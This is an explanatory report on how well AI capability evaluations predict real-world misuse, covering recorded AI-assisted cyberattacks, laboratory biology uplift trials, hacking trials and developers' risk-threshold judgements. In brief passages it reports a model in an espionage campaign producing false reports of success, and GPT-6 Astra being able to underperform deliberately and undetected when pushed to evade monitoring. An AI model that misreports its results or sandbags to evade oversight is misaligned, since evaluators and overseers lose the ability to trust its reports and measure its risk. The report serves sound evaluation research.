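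The second figure, however, is a poor measure of progress. With 30 attempts per task, newer models found fewer of these other flaws than older ones. Anthropic attributes this to newer models being better at finding the flaw they were told to look for. If a test gives the model a different goal from the real activity, a number that looks closer to that activity can fall even as the model's underlying ability improves.

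### Why recorded attacks are a poor criterion

A public record of an attack depends on several things besides the model's ability. If people make *n* attempts with a model, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a success becomes public and traceable to the model with probability *d*, then the expected number of recorded attacks is

*R* = *n* × *p* × *d*

Suppose criminals make 2,000 attempts with a weak model that anyone can use. If 5% succeed and a tenth of those become public, the public record will include ten attacks. Now suppose a few people get access to a much stronger model and make ten attempts, of which eight succeed. If each success again has a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, there is a 43% chance that none of the eight does (0.9^8). The strong model might therefore have no recorded attacks, even though each attempt with it is 16 times as likely to succeed.

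**Secrecy lowers *d*.** Spies try to avoid detection, and victims have reasons to stay quiet. A developer can see only how people use its own models, as Anthropic acknowledges, and nobody monitors an open-weight model that an attacker runs on a private computer. The chance of disclosure also changes over time. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of their study, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

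The organizations that report attacks also have interests of their own. Anthropic sells the models that attackers misused and the safeguards meant to stop them. It also sells models to defenders. Criminals exaggerate to frighten victims into paying. Anthropic reports, for example, that one group *claimed* it could control the chargers in electric-car owners' homes. The model's logs aren't reliable either, since GTG-1002's model produced false reports of success.

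**Motives and safeguards affect which attacks are attempted and which are completed.** The Chinese-speaking group scanned organizations around the world but did hands-on work only against victims in China. Three known victims among 50 targets therefore don't imply a 6% success rate, because the group never seriously attacked many of the others. Safeguards can also end an attempt before it succeeds. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts as it found them, and some of the 30 targets might otherwise have been breached.

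Defenders also use AI models, which affects how often real attacks succeed. Once Mozilla repairs a flaw that a model found, attackers can no longer use it against updated browsers. If defenders use new models as quickly as attackers do, attacks may succeed no more often than before, even though the models are much more capable. A low success rate would then be evidence of good defenses.

**Attacks also come some time after models become capable of them, and public reports come later still.** If GTG-1002 used one of the three likely models, Anthropic had released that model between May and August 2025. The company detected the campaign in September and described it in November. Its next detailed collection of cases came out in September 2026 and included attacks from December 2025. The lack of a known criminal attack with GPT-6 Astra by late 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what criminals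 could do with it.

A small number of recorded attacks can't show that a model is incapable. A successful attack is better evidence of what a model can do, but its success rate is unknown unless somebody also counts the failures. One of the groups in Anthropic's 2026 account attacked about 30 AI companies in four days by repeating a method that had worked once. Even a full list of the results would not amount to 30 independent trials, because a method that works against one company tends to work against others with the same weakness.

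## Do biology benchmarks predict what people can do in a laboratory?

Testers can't wait for real biological attacks to check their predictions, but they can give volunteers a laboratory and harmless materials and compare how far they get with and without an AI model. Researchers ran the largest public trial of this kind in 2025, when models already outscored most virologists on written questions. Novices with models completed the trial's main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet.

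### Written questions

Each laboratory question in the Virology Capabilities Test lists 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must select all the true ones. Zhang, whose study of novices used this test among others, notes that the best reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within their own specialties.

The format partly explains the experts' low scores, which averaged about 21% on the questions without images. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get every statement right in about 21% of seven-statement questions (0.8^7). An expert with that score may still know a good deal about laboratory work. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and, unlike in a real laboratory, could not ask colleagues.

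The comparison is still good evidence that the model can give useful answers to well-posed questions about virology. But experts wrote those questions in technical language, and a novice whose experiment has failed has to write his own. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the laboratory trial, points out that novices may not know what to ask next or notice when an answer is wrong.

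### Novices at a computer

Zhang's 2026 study tested whether novices could get useful answers from AI models. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with the models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills typically did one longer problem each, with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

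The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, although the experts could use only the internet and had a short time limit. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

The ratio is large partly because the novices did so badly on their own. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, puts their accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them. Even with help, they got most answers wrong. (The rounded percentages give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably includes a statistical adjustment.)

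Several features of the study could have biased the result. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which probably made the models more useful to them than to an ordinary novice. On one virology problem, the organizers gave participants the research paper behind the task, which probably reduced the advantage of having a model. The written questions involved only ten people, so their individual habits could have greatly affected the results.

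A novice can answer a written question by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory somebody still has to carry out the model's instructions, even if they are perfect.

### Novices in a laboratory

The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 and summarizes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

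All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before they learned which group they were in. They also had safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The organizers gave them goals rather than protocols and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which group had produced each sample.

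Three of the five tasks formed the core series: keeping human cells growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together they represent the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring the amount of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a sample.

| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
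|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was in growing cells, where chance would produce a difference at least that large in the models' favor about 6% of the time if the models had no effect. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The model group also succeeded at it about six days earlier on average. This is suggestive evidence of a benefit, but the researchers compared several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive.

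Completion rates don't show how far the unsuccessful participants got, so the researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The 21 leads are not independent evidence, because a group ahead at one step of a task will usually be ahead at the next. In DNA assembly, the model group led at every step except the last, where it was slightly behind. Getting further therefore doesn't guarantee finishing, though it might lead to more completions if people had longer than eight weeks.

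### Why nine completions leave so much uncertain

Only nine people completed the core sequence, four with models and five without. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. If one more person with models had succeeded and one fewer without, the ratio would have been 1.23.

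The researchers had planned for many more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the sequence, which would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and somewhat better evidence against a much larger effect.

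The researchers later pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' skill. They estimated that AI models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Their estimate for the core sequence was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), even though the observed ratio was below 1, because the statistical model also used the better results from other tasks. Pooling results this way makes sense only if the benefits on different tasks are related. If the benefit for growing cells does little to predict the benefit for assembling DNA, the range should be wider.

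The range for a typical laboratory task ends at 2.62, and the range in Zhang's computer-based study begins at 2.63. These ranges suggest that the models helped less in the laboratory, but part of the difference arises because a ratio can't rise far when the comparison group already does well. More than half of the internet group grew cells, so even a perfect success rate in the model group would have given a ratio of only 1.8. In percentage points, the gain on that task (13.5) was about the same as the gain on the computer-based questions (12).

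DNA assembly and virus production are fairer comparisons, because few people managed either with the internet alone. A fourfold increase would have raised the success rate to about 70% in DNA assembly and almost 50% in virus production. The actual rates were 16% and 18%, so the large relative gain on written questions did not carry over to these tasks.

The trial also measured how often novices succeed more precisely than how much the models helped them. Four of 77 people completed the sequence, which implies a true success rate of roughly 2% to 13% under the same conditions. Most novices with mid-2025 models would therefore fail to complete it in eight weeks, regardless of how the groups' success rates compare.

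### What forecasters had expected

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey that asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict the results. The table shows their median forecasts of how many participants would complete the core sequence.

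| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The median forecast for the model group was about five times too high. For the internet group, 12% was within the range of chance variation, so most forecasters mainly overestimated how much the models would help.

The virology experts greatly overestimated how well both groups would do, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But their median forecasts imply that models would multiply success by about 1.3, which is close to the estimate from the pooled analysis. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may therefore have been better at predicting the ratio, although the superforecasters were best at predicting the level of success. This comparison is tentative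 because there were only 17 virologists and the ratio is so uncertain.

The survey also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 of the 65 who answered both times did not change their estimate. The forecasters said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. They therefore judged that a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk. This is an opinion about how trial results relate to real-world risk, and there is no record of outbreaks to check it against.

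### Hands-on skill

One explanation for the result is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people find hard to put into words. A model can describe how to avoid contaminating a sample, but a beginner may still contaminate it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show movements instead of describing them in text.

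Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that people rely too much on the tacit-knowledge explanation. They separate routine skills, such as handling liquids and following a protocol, from expert judgment, such as working out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has documented. They think that expert judgment takes years to acquire, but that the simplest routes to misuse need only routine skills. They point out that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that high-school students compete in genetic engineering contests.

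Those students usually have teachers, and the trial's participants did not. But Jia and colleagues estimate that learning manual techniques without supervision takes weeks, and that learning to run a whole protocol reliably takes weeks to months. If they are right, the eight-week trial may have ended just as many participants were becoming competent, and its low completion rate would be a poor guide to what a determined person could do in a year.

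The results for individual tasks partly support both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which depends on skills that beginners traditionally learn from a mentor. Far fewer people produced a virus, although failures at that task could come from poor planning as well as poor manual skill.

The models gave no apparent benefit in DNA assembly. This is harder to explain by a lack of manual skill, because much of the planning for DNA assembly takes place on a computer, where a model should be most useful. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that models would help most with this task, raising success from 58.5% to 85.5%, and least with growing cells, from 53% to 58%, but the largest gain was in growing cells.

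### Poor questions

The participants may also have been bad at using the models. Some sent them almost no text, while others used up to 1.4 million tokens over the eight weeks. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. Zhang's finding that models alone often beat assisted novices also suggests that novices use models poorly.

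However, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Uploading more images made no clear difference either. This is evidence against the idea that participants just needed to use the models more, but it isn't conclusive. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit. The number of questions is also a poor measure of their quality.

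Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them. The two groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so the disappointment probably had something to do with the models rather than the difficulty of the work. These reports don't show whether the models gave bad answers or the participants failed to get good ones.

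### Wrong advice

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked for bad answers from the models in the records of the trial. Their team from SecureBio and the research organization RAND compared participants' conversations with the models to the laboratory notebooks. They focused on the part of DNA assembly in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and a suitable method for joining them. These choices require no manual skill, and a model with enough information should be able to get them right.

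In the model group, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials for the task, and 12 succeeded. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt and another four used the right combination with the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. The original analysis had overstated how many people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it. It counted 56 participants as having requested the correct materials, 44 of whom failed, but many had also requested wrong pieces of DNA.

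The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that mistakes by the models may explain part of the trial's low uplift. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a new trial might show more uplift.

Even with good advice, the others would probably have succeeded less than 41% of the time, because the 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or knowledgeable, and so better at the laboratory work too. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 41% is wide, at about 26% to 59%. Of the 29, 17 still failed, so manual skill or some other obstacle in the laboratory remained important.

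The counts also come only from the group that had models. The internet group, which had no advice from models, succeeded at DNA assembly at almost the same rate (18%, against 16% for the group with models). Bad advice can therefore explain why the models failed to help, but there is little sign that the models left people worse off than an internet search would have. Some participants may also have ignored correct advice or left out information the model needed.

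Better advice might have helped more people assemble the DNA correctly. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, roughly 25 would have done so. That is 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the internet group. But the core sequence also required producing a virus, which only 18% of the model group managed. Unless better advice also improved that task, or left people more time for it, no more than 18% could have completed the whole sequence.

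No novice in the reanalysis worked in a laboratory with a 2026 model. The finding that newer models give better advice is therefore another computer-based result. It does not show whether better advice leads to more success in the laboratory, which the trial was designed to test. Accurate advice is a surrogate for that success, much as a regular heartbeat was a surrogate for survival in the heart-drug trial.

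### The trial is also a toy target

The trial was far more realistic than a question set, but it was still a simplified stand-in for making a weapon. Its conditions could bias both the success rate and the estimated uplift, possibly in different directions.

| Feature of the trial | Effect on the success rate, compared with a real attempt | Effect on the estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless virus that is easier to make than influenza | Too high | Unclear, because a harder task gives a model more to help with but also more ways for a novice to fail |
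| Laboratory and materials supplied | Too high | Too low if models help people obtain and set up equipment |
| Separate tasks, some of them simplified | Too high | Too low if models help people plan a whole project |
| Mostly students, half of them from biological fields | Too high for the general public, too low for trained biologists | Unclear |
| Eight weeks, with no study at home and no help from other people | Too low | Unclear, though people who learn to use models well may gain more over time |
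| Models without their usual filters | Too high for someone using a protected model | Too high for someone using a protected model |
| Models from mid-2025 | Too low for someone using a newer model | Too low if newer models give better help |

Of these, the supplied laboratory may matter most for the success rate. Someone working in secret would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention, then notice when a faulty machine was spoiling the results. Participants in the trial also did not have to combine their tasks into a single project. A participant who completed all three core tasks had therefore shown useful skills, but not the ability to make a dangerous virus alone.

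On the other hand, the trial could understate what a more motivated attacker could do. The organizers paid participants by the hour, and 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. A determined attacker might persist longer, and might have a friend with laboratory training, whom the trial's rules would have excluded.

The success rates of 5.2% and 6.6% also depend on where the researchers set the threshold, and a stricter one could have given lower rates. After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the amount of virus that participants had to produce to a fifth of the original requirement, because the supplied materials had made the higher target unrealistic. They did this before they knew who was in which group, so the change should not have favored either one.

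METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. It stresses that they may underestimate it, because participants had little time to learn to use the models and other people may later build tools that make the models more useful. It proposes repeating trials about twice a year, which would be expensive, since this one cost $1.9 million. The table gives reasons for errors in both directions, but nobody has measured how large any of these errors is.

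### Experts and newer models

Other laboratory evidence is sparse. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory*, compared about ten novices with and without AI models as they tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. The results suggested a benefit but were not statistically significant. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large effect, so it adds little to the estimate from the larger trial.

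No published trials appear to measure how much AI models help experts in a laboratory. Developers have tested people with doctorates in biology, but on written plans. METR notes that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define when the task is new research rather than an established procedure. The novice result doesn't show how much models would help experts, who have less to learn from a model but can ask better questions, reject bad advice and carry out good advice competently.

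Some evidence suggests that a model's ideas can work in a real laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 suggested changes that made a DNA assembly procedure 79 times as efficient. Participants in the Active Site trial had access to GPT-5 for about the last two weeks, yet the model group did no better than the internet group at assembling DNA. These results are compatible because improving a procedure is a different task from helping a beginner carry one out. The trial measured what novices got out of the models, which may be much less than the models could contribute to a laboratory.

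Newer benchmarks try to include more of the decisions that people face in real laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy charts and images in older tests may leave out the ambiguity of everyday results. *Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in LabBench*, gave models the records from 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment, and asked the models to choose it instead. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. Other choices may also have been good, so a low score doesn't always mean bad advice.

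The models in that test were good at interpreting past experiments but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the models showed that they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist might be able to supply such a hint, but a novice probably could not. If so, a trial with novices could find little uplift from a model that would greatly help an expert.

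Benchmark scores alone can't show whether the laboratory result has changed since 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a distinct jump. A novice might still get much more help from it than from a 2025 model if it makes fewer mistakes on the few steps where an error stops the experiment from working. The forecasters expected only 7% of the model group to complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models. They made that prediction before Rodriguez and colleagues reported how often the participants had followed an unworkable plan.

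## What follows from passing an easy test, and what from failing it?

People often treat failing an easy test as stronger evidence than passing it. If a model can't break into a small, undefended network, it presumably can't break into a large, defended one, so a fail is reassuring. If it does break into the small network, it might still fail against the large one, so a pass proves little. OpenAI applied this reasoning in December 2025, when it treated excellent results on its hacking tests as necessary but not sufficient for a "High" rating. But a fail is reassuring only if a dangerous model would almost certainly pass the easy test.

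### The argument in numbers

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it could do serious harm in the field. They give it an easy test that 95% of dangerous models and 50% of harmless ones would pass. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is dangerous if it fails:

*P*(dangerous | fail) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.02

If 20 of 100 such models are dangerous, one of those 20 fails, along with 40 of the 80 harmless ones, so one of the 41 models that fail is dangerous (about 2%). The other 19 dangerous models pass, along with 40 harmless ones, so 19 of the 59 that pass are dangerous (about 32%). A fail therefore changes the testers' view much more than a pass does.

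These results depend on the two pass rates:

| | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |
| Weak elicitation | 60% | 50% | 17% | 23% |
| Very easy test | 95% | 90% | 11% | 21% |

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and removal of refusals. If testers do it badly, many dangerous models fail the test, so a fail lowers the probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%. Weak elicitation would probably make more harmless models fail too. If the harmless models' pass rate fell to 30%, the probability after a fail would be about 13%, still five times as high as in the original example.

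Testers learn almost nothing when a model passes a very easy test, because nearly every model does. In Booz Allen's study of 18 models, almost all scored near the maximum at finding a planted flaw, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. All nine models tested on a real flaw in a large software library scored zero, although Booz Allen says Claude Mythos understood that flaw well enough to exploit it.

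How low the chance of danger must be before a developer can leave out a safeguard depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that leaving out a necessary safeguard would do ten times as much harm as adding an unnecessary one. The developer should then add the safeguard whenever the chance of danger is above 1/11, or about 9%. At 20%, the developer should add it even without a test, and a pass doesn't change that decision. A fail changes it only if it lowers the chance below 9%, as it does in the original example (2%) but not with weak elicitation (17%).

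More tests help if a model can fail them for different reasons. A second failure, on an independent test with the same pass rates as the first, would lower the probability from 2% to about 0.25%. But if the model failed both tests because it lacked the same tool, the second failure adds almost no evidence.

A pass can also be strong evidence of real-world capability if causing the harm in question is no harder than passing the test, as when a government is worried about attacks on small, weakly defended companies.

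The argument also holds only if a model that fails easy tasks will fail hard ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* contains an exception. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, solved only nine of 14 easy hacking challenges, while most of the other models solved all or nearly all. Yet it solved the second-highest number of hard challenges. A tester who used only the easy challenges would have underestimated Beam.

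### RAND's trial and retest

AISI commissioned RAND to run a trial measuring how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of hacking tasks. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, as chatbots.

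Most of the estimated benefits of AI access were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. The novices benefited most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think the models gave them some basic skills, more motivation to continue, or both. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups.

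RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved each challenge in under an hour. The whole set cost less than $20 in model usage. The trial's participants had eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process froze. The retest shows what AI could do in April 2026, a month before RAND published the trial.

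Anyone who had taken the trial as evidence that these attacks would stay out of novices' reach would have been wrong within months. But RAND changed both the model and the way of using it, so the retest can't show how much each change contributed:

| | Chatbot helping a person | Agent doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | No result |
| 2026 models | No result | Solved every challenge |

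Other results suggest that both changes mattered. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 38% of Cybench when it worked as an agent, and Opus 4.6 solved every Cybench task that Anthropic ran. An agent using a 2025 model would therefore probably have solved some of RAND's challenges but not all. The software around a model can matter just as much. In Booz Allen's study, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 13 by itself to Claude Mythos's 80, but Sonnet caught up once it had an attack harness.

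Attackers were already using agents in 2025. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which ran on Claude Code, in the month RAND's trial began. The trial's results therefore probably understate what a capable group could do with the models of the time, though they may be fairly accurate for a novice with a chatbot.

The retest also has weaknesses. RAND's researchers ran the agent, so the claim that novices would do equally well is an inference, though a plausible one given how simple the prompts were. One model also saved time and money by using progress that another model had left on the target, so solving every challenge from a clean start might cost somewhat more. The targets in both studies were passive, so neither result shows how novices would do against a company with active defenders.

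### When a fail reflects the test conditions

A model may fail a test because the testers stopped it too early. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped Claude Mythos Preview at 10 million tokens, it would have recorded all ten attempts as failures instead of seven.

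Even AISI's limit of 100 million tokens may be too low, since its April runs were still improving at that point. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, and found that performance did not level off at any token budget it tested.

Token budgets affect narrow tasks too. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% with 50 million, a rise of about 5.4 points per doubling. A developer with a 20% threshold would clear that model if it tested with 2 million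 tokens, but not with 50 million.

The larger budget is cheap for an attacker. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testers pay more because they need to run many tasks, with several attempts at each.

Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget than older ones do, as AISI and Irregular found when they gave both the same type of supporting software. A limit that was high enough for last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's, so the test would understate how much models have improved. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated rate of progress is about 60% higher with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

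Testers can check whether a small token budget caused a fail by plotting success against budget. If the curve has flattened, more tokens probably wouldn't have changed the result, and the fail is more convincing. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. A model usually can't check its answer to a biology question this way, so if it fails, a small budget is less likely to be the reason.

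A model can also fail before it reaches the part of the test that matters. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems of Cooling Tower, the range with industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model later completed that range. AISI points out that capability can jump between versions of one model, so a fail applies only to the version tested.

Refusals cause similar problems. The Next Web reports that one model in Booz Allen's study declined a task because it had no login details, while a related model tuned for security work carried it out. A model may also deliberately perform below its ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

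### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

Developers use test results to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is "Critical", which a model can reach by exploiting zero-days in many hardened real-world systems or by carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. The company had made that judgment the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the new requirements.

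"Cannot rule out" is a modest claim. It requires only strong results on easier tests and no convincing failure on a harder one, so it follows from the evidence OpenAI described. But as models improve, fewer will fail the easier tests. If every new model passes them, OpenAI will need harder tests to tell which ones are Critical.

On September 1, OpenAI went further and said that Astra met the threshold. That claim requires positive evidence, which OpenAI had by then. Astra had attacked a hardened browser and Chrome's JavaScript engine. It had also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. This is strong evidence that Astra could exploit some hardened systems. But OpenAI's definition requires "many", and a browser and an operating system are only two kinds of target, so the company had to assume that the ability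 would extend to others. Irregular's results only partly support that assumption, because Astra solved many of the challenges on real systems but none of the hardest.

### Amazon's Nova Premier

In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) conclude that Nova Premier is safe to release. It answered more security questions correctly than its predecessor, Nova Pro, but did no better on 40 public capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. The researchers infer that its greater knowledge had not made it more capable of real attacks.

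The challenge results don't support that inference, because the testers left Amazon's content filters on. In one challenge, the model had already planned its attack when the filters stopped it from writing the final code. Krishna and colleagues suggest that safety training, rather than a lack of technical knowledge, stopped it in several others. If so, the failures show little about what the model could do without those restraints. The testers also counted only what the model solved in a single response, whereas an attacker could keep trying.

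The results do give some support to the narrower conclusion that the filtered product doesn't readily carry out attacks for its users. Amazon's security teams tested this more directly by trying to get the model to write malware that escapes detection, but refusals or filters intervened. Neither test shows what would happen if someone got around the filters.

METR raised a similar concern when it reviewed Amazon's tests of whether the model could automate AI research. It saw no sign that refusals were hiding the model's ability on the research tasks. But filters had been active during another set of tests, and METR recommended repeating some of those with the safeguards off.

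In biology, the model passed the easy test. Nemesys Insights, an outside assessor, gave it 120 prompts. It answered 78 directly, including 44 that experts thought it should definitely refuse. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys called this ability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold of helping a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

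That description is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the model is below the threshold. By Bayes' rule, a pass should make the testers more worried, even if only slightly. To conclude that the model is safe, Amazon needs a harder test that a dangerous model would pass and this one failed. The closest candidate is a benchmark on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where Nova Premier scored 23% and Nova Pro 10%. The Active Site trial found that scores on written tests are a poor guide to what novices can do in a laboratory, so the low score is only weak reassurance.

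### Meta's Code World Model

Meta had more at stake in its assessment of Code World Model because it planned to publish the model's weights and would not be able to withdraw them. Under its framework, Meta assesses whether a model could automatically take over a well-protected corporate network, or exploit critical zero-days in popular software before defenders fix them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes tests of simpler abilities that such attacks would require.

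Code World Model mostly failed these tests. With ten attempts at each task, it solved ten of the 40 Cybench challenges and one of Meta's 12 private exploitation challenges. It also failed to take over any of ten practice machines from the training site Hack The Box, although Meta had told it which kinds of flaws were present. When it failed a step on one of these machines, Meta supplied the answer and let it try the next step. This avoided the problem AISI had with Cooling Tower, where an early obstacle hid a model's ability on later steps. Code World Model still completed only 41% of the steps on average.

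This failure is fairly convincing because the tasks were much easier than the attacks Meta was worried about. Each attempt lasted at most 15 minutes, but Meta had found that successful attempts usually finished well before then, so a longer limit would probably have made little difference. A more serious limitation is that the model could use only a command line and Python. Meta acknowledges that better tools might have revealed more ability.

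Meta also did not retrain the model to remove its refusals or improve its hacking, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is doubtful for an open-weight model, since a single expert could retrain it and share the result with others. The tests are therefore better evidence of what the model can do as released than of what it could do after others modify it.

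Meta's "moderate" risk rating also rests on a comparison. Code World Model did about as well as, or worse than, three other open models, so Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add much risk. A comparison can be informative even with limited tools, if the limits hold every model back equally. But none of the four models took over any of the practice machines, so the test was too hard to show whether they are equally capable.

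Comparing a new model with existing ones also does not measure how dangerous the existing ones are. If each of ten new models were 5% more capable than the one before, every release would look like a small change, but the last model would be 63% more capable than the original model (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63).

### Reflection's Beam

Reflection used a similar comparison for Beam and rated its hacking risk "Limited", meaning no material increase over comparable open-weight models. Beam attempted 50 private challenges from Irregular. The two best models in the comparison solved 31, and Beam did not solve the only expert challenge. Reflection had not adapted its agent software for hacking and accepts that better software could raise Beam's score considerably. It argues that the drop in score from medium to hard challenges is too large for this to change its conclusion.

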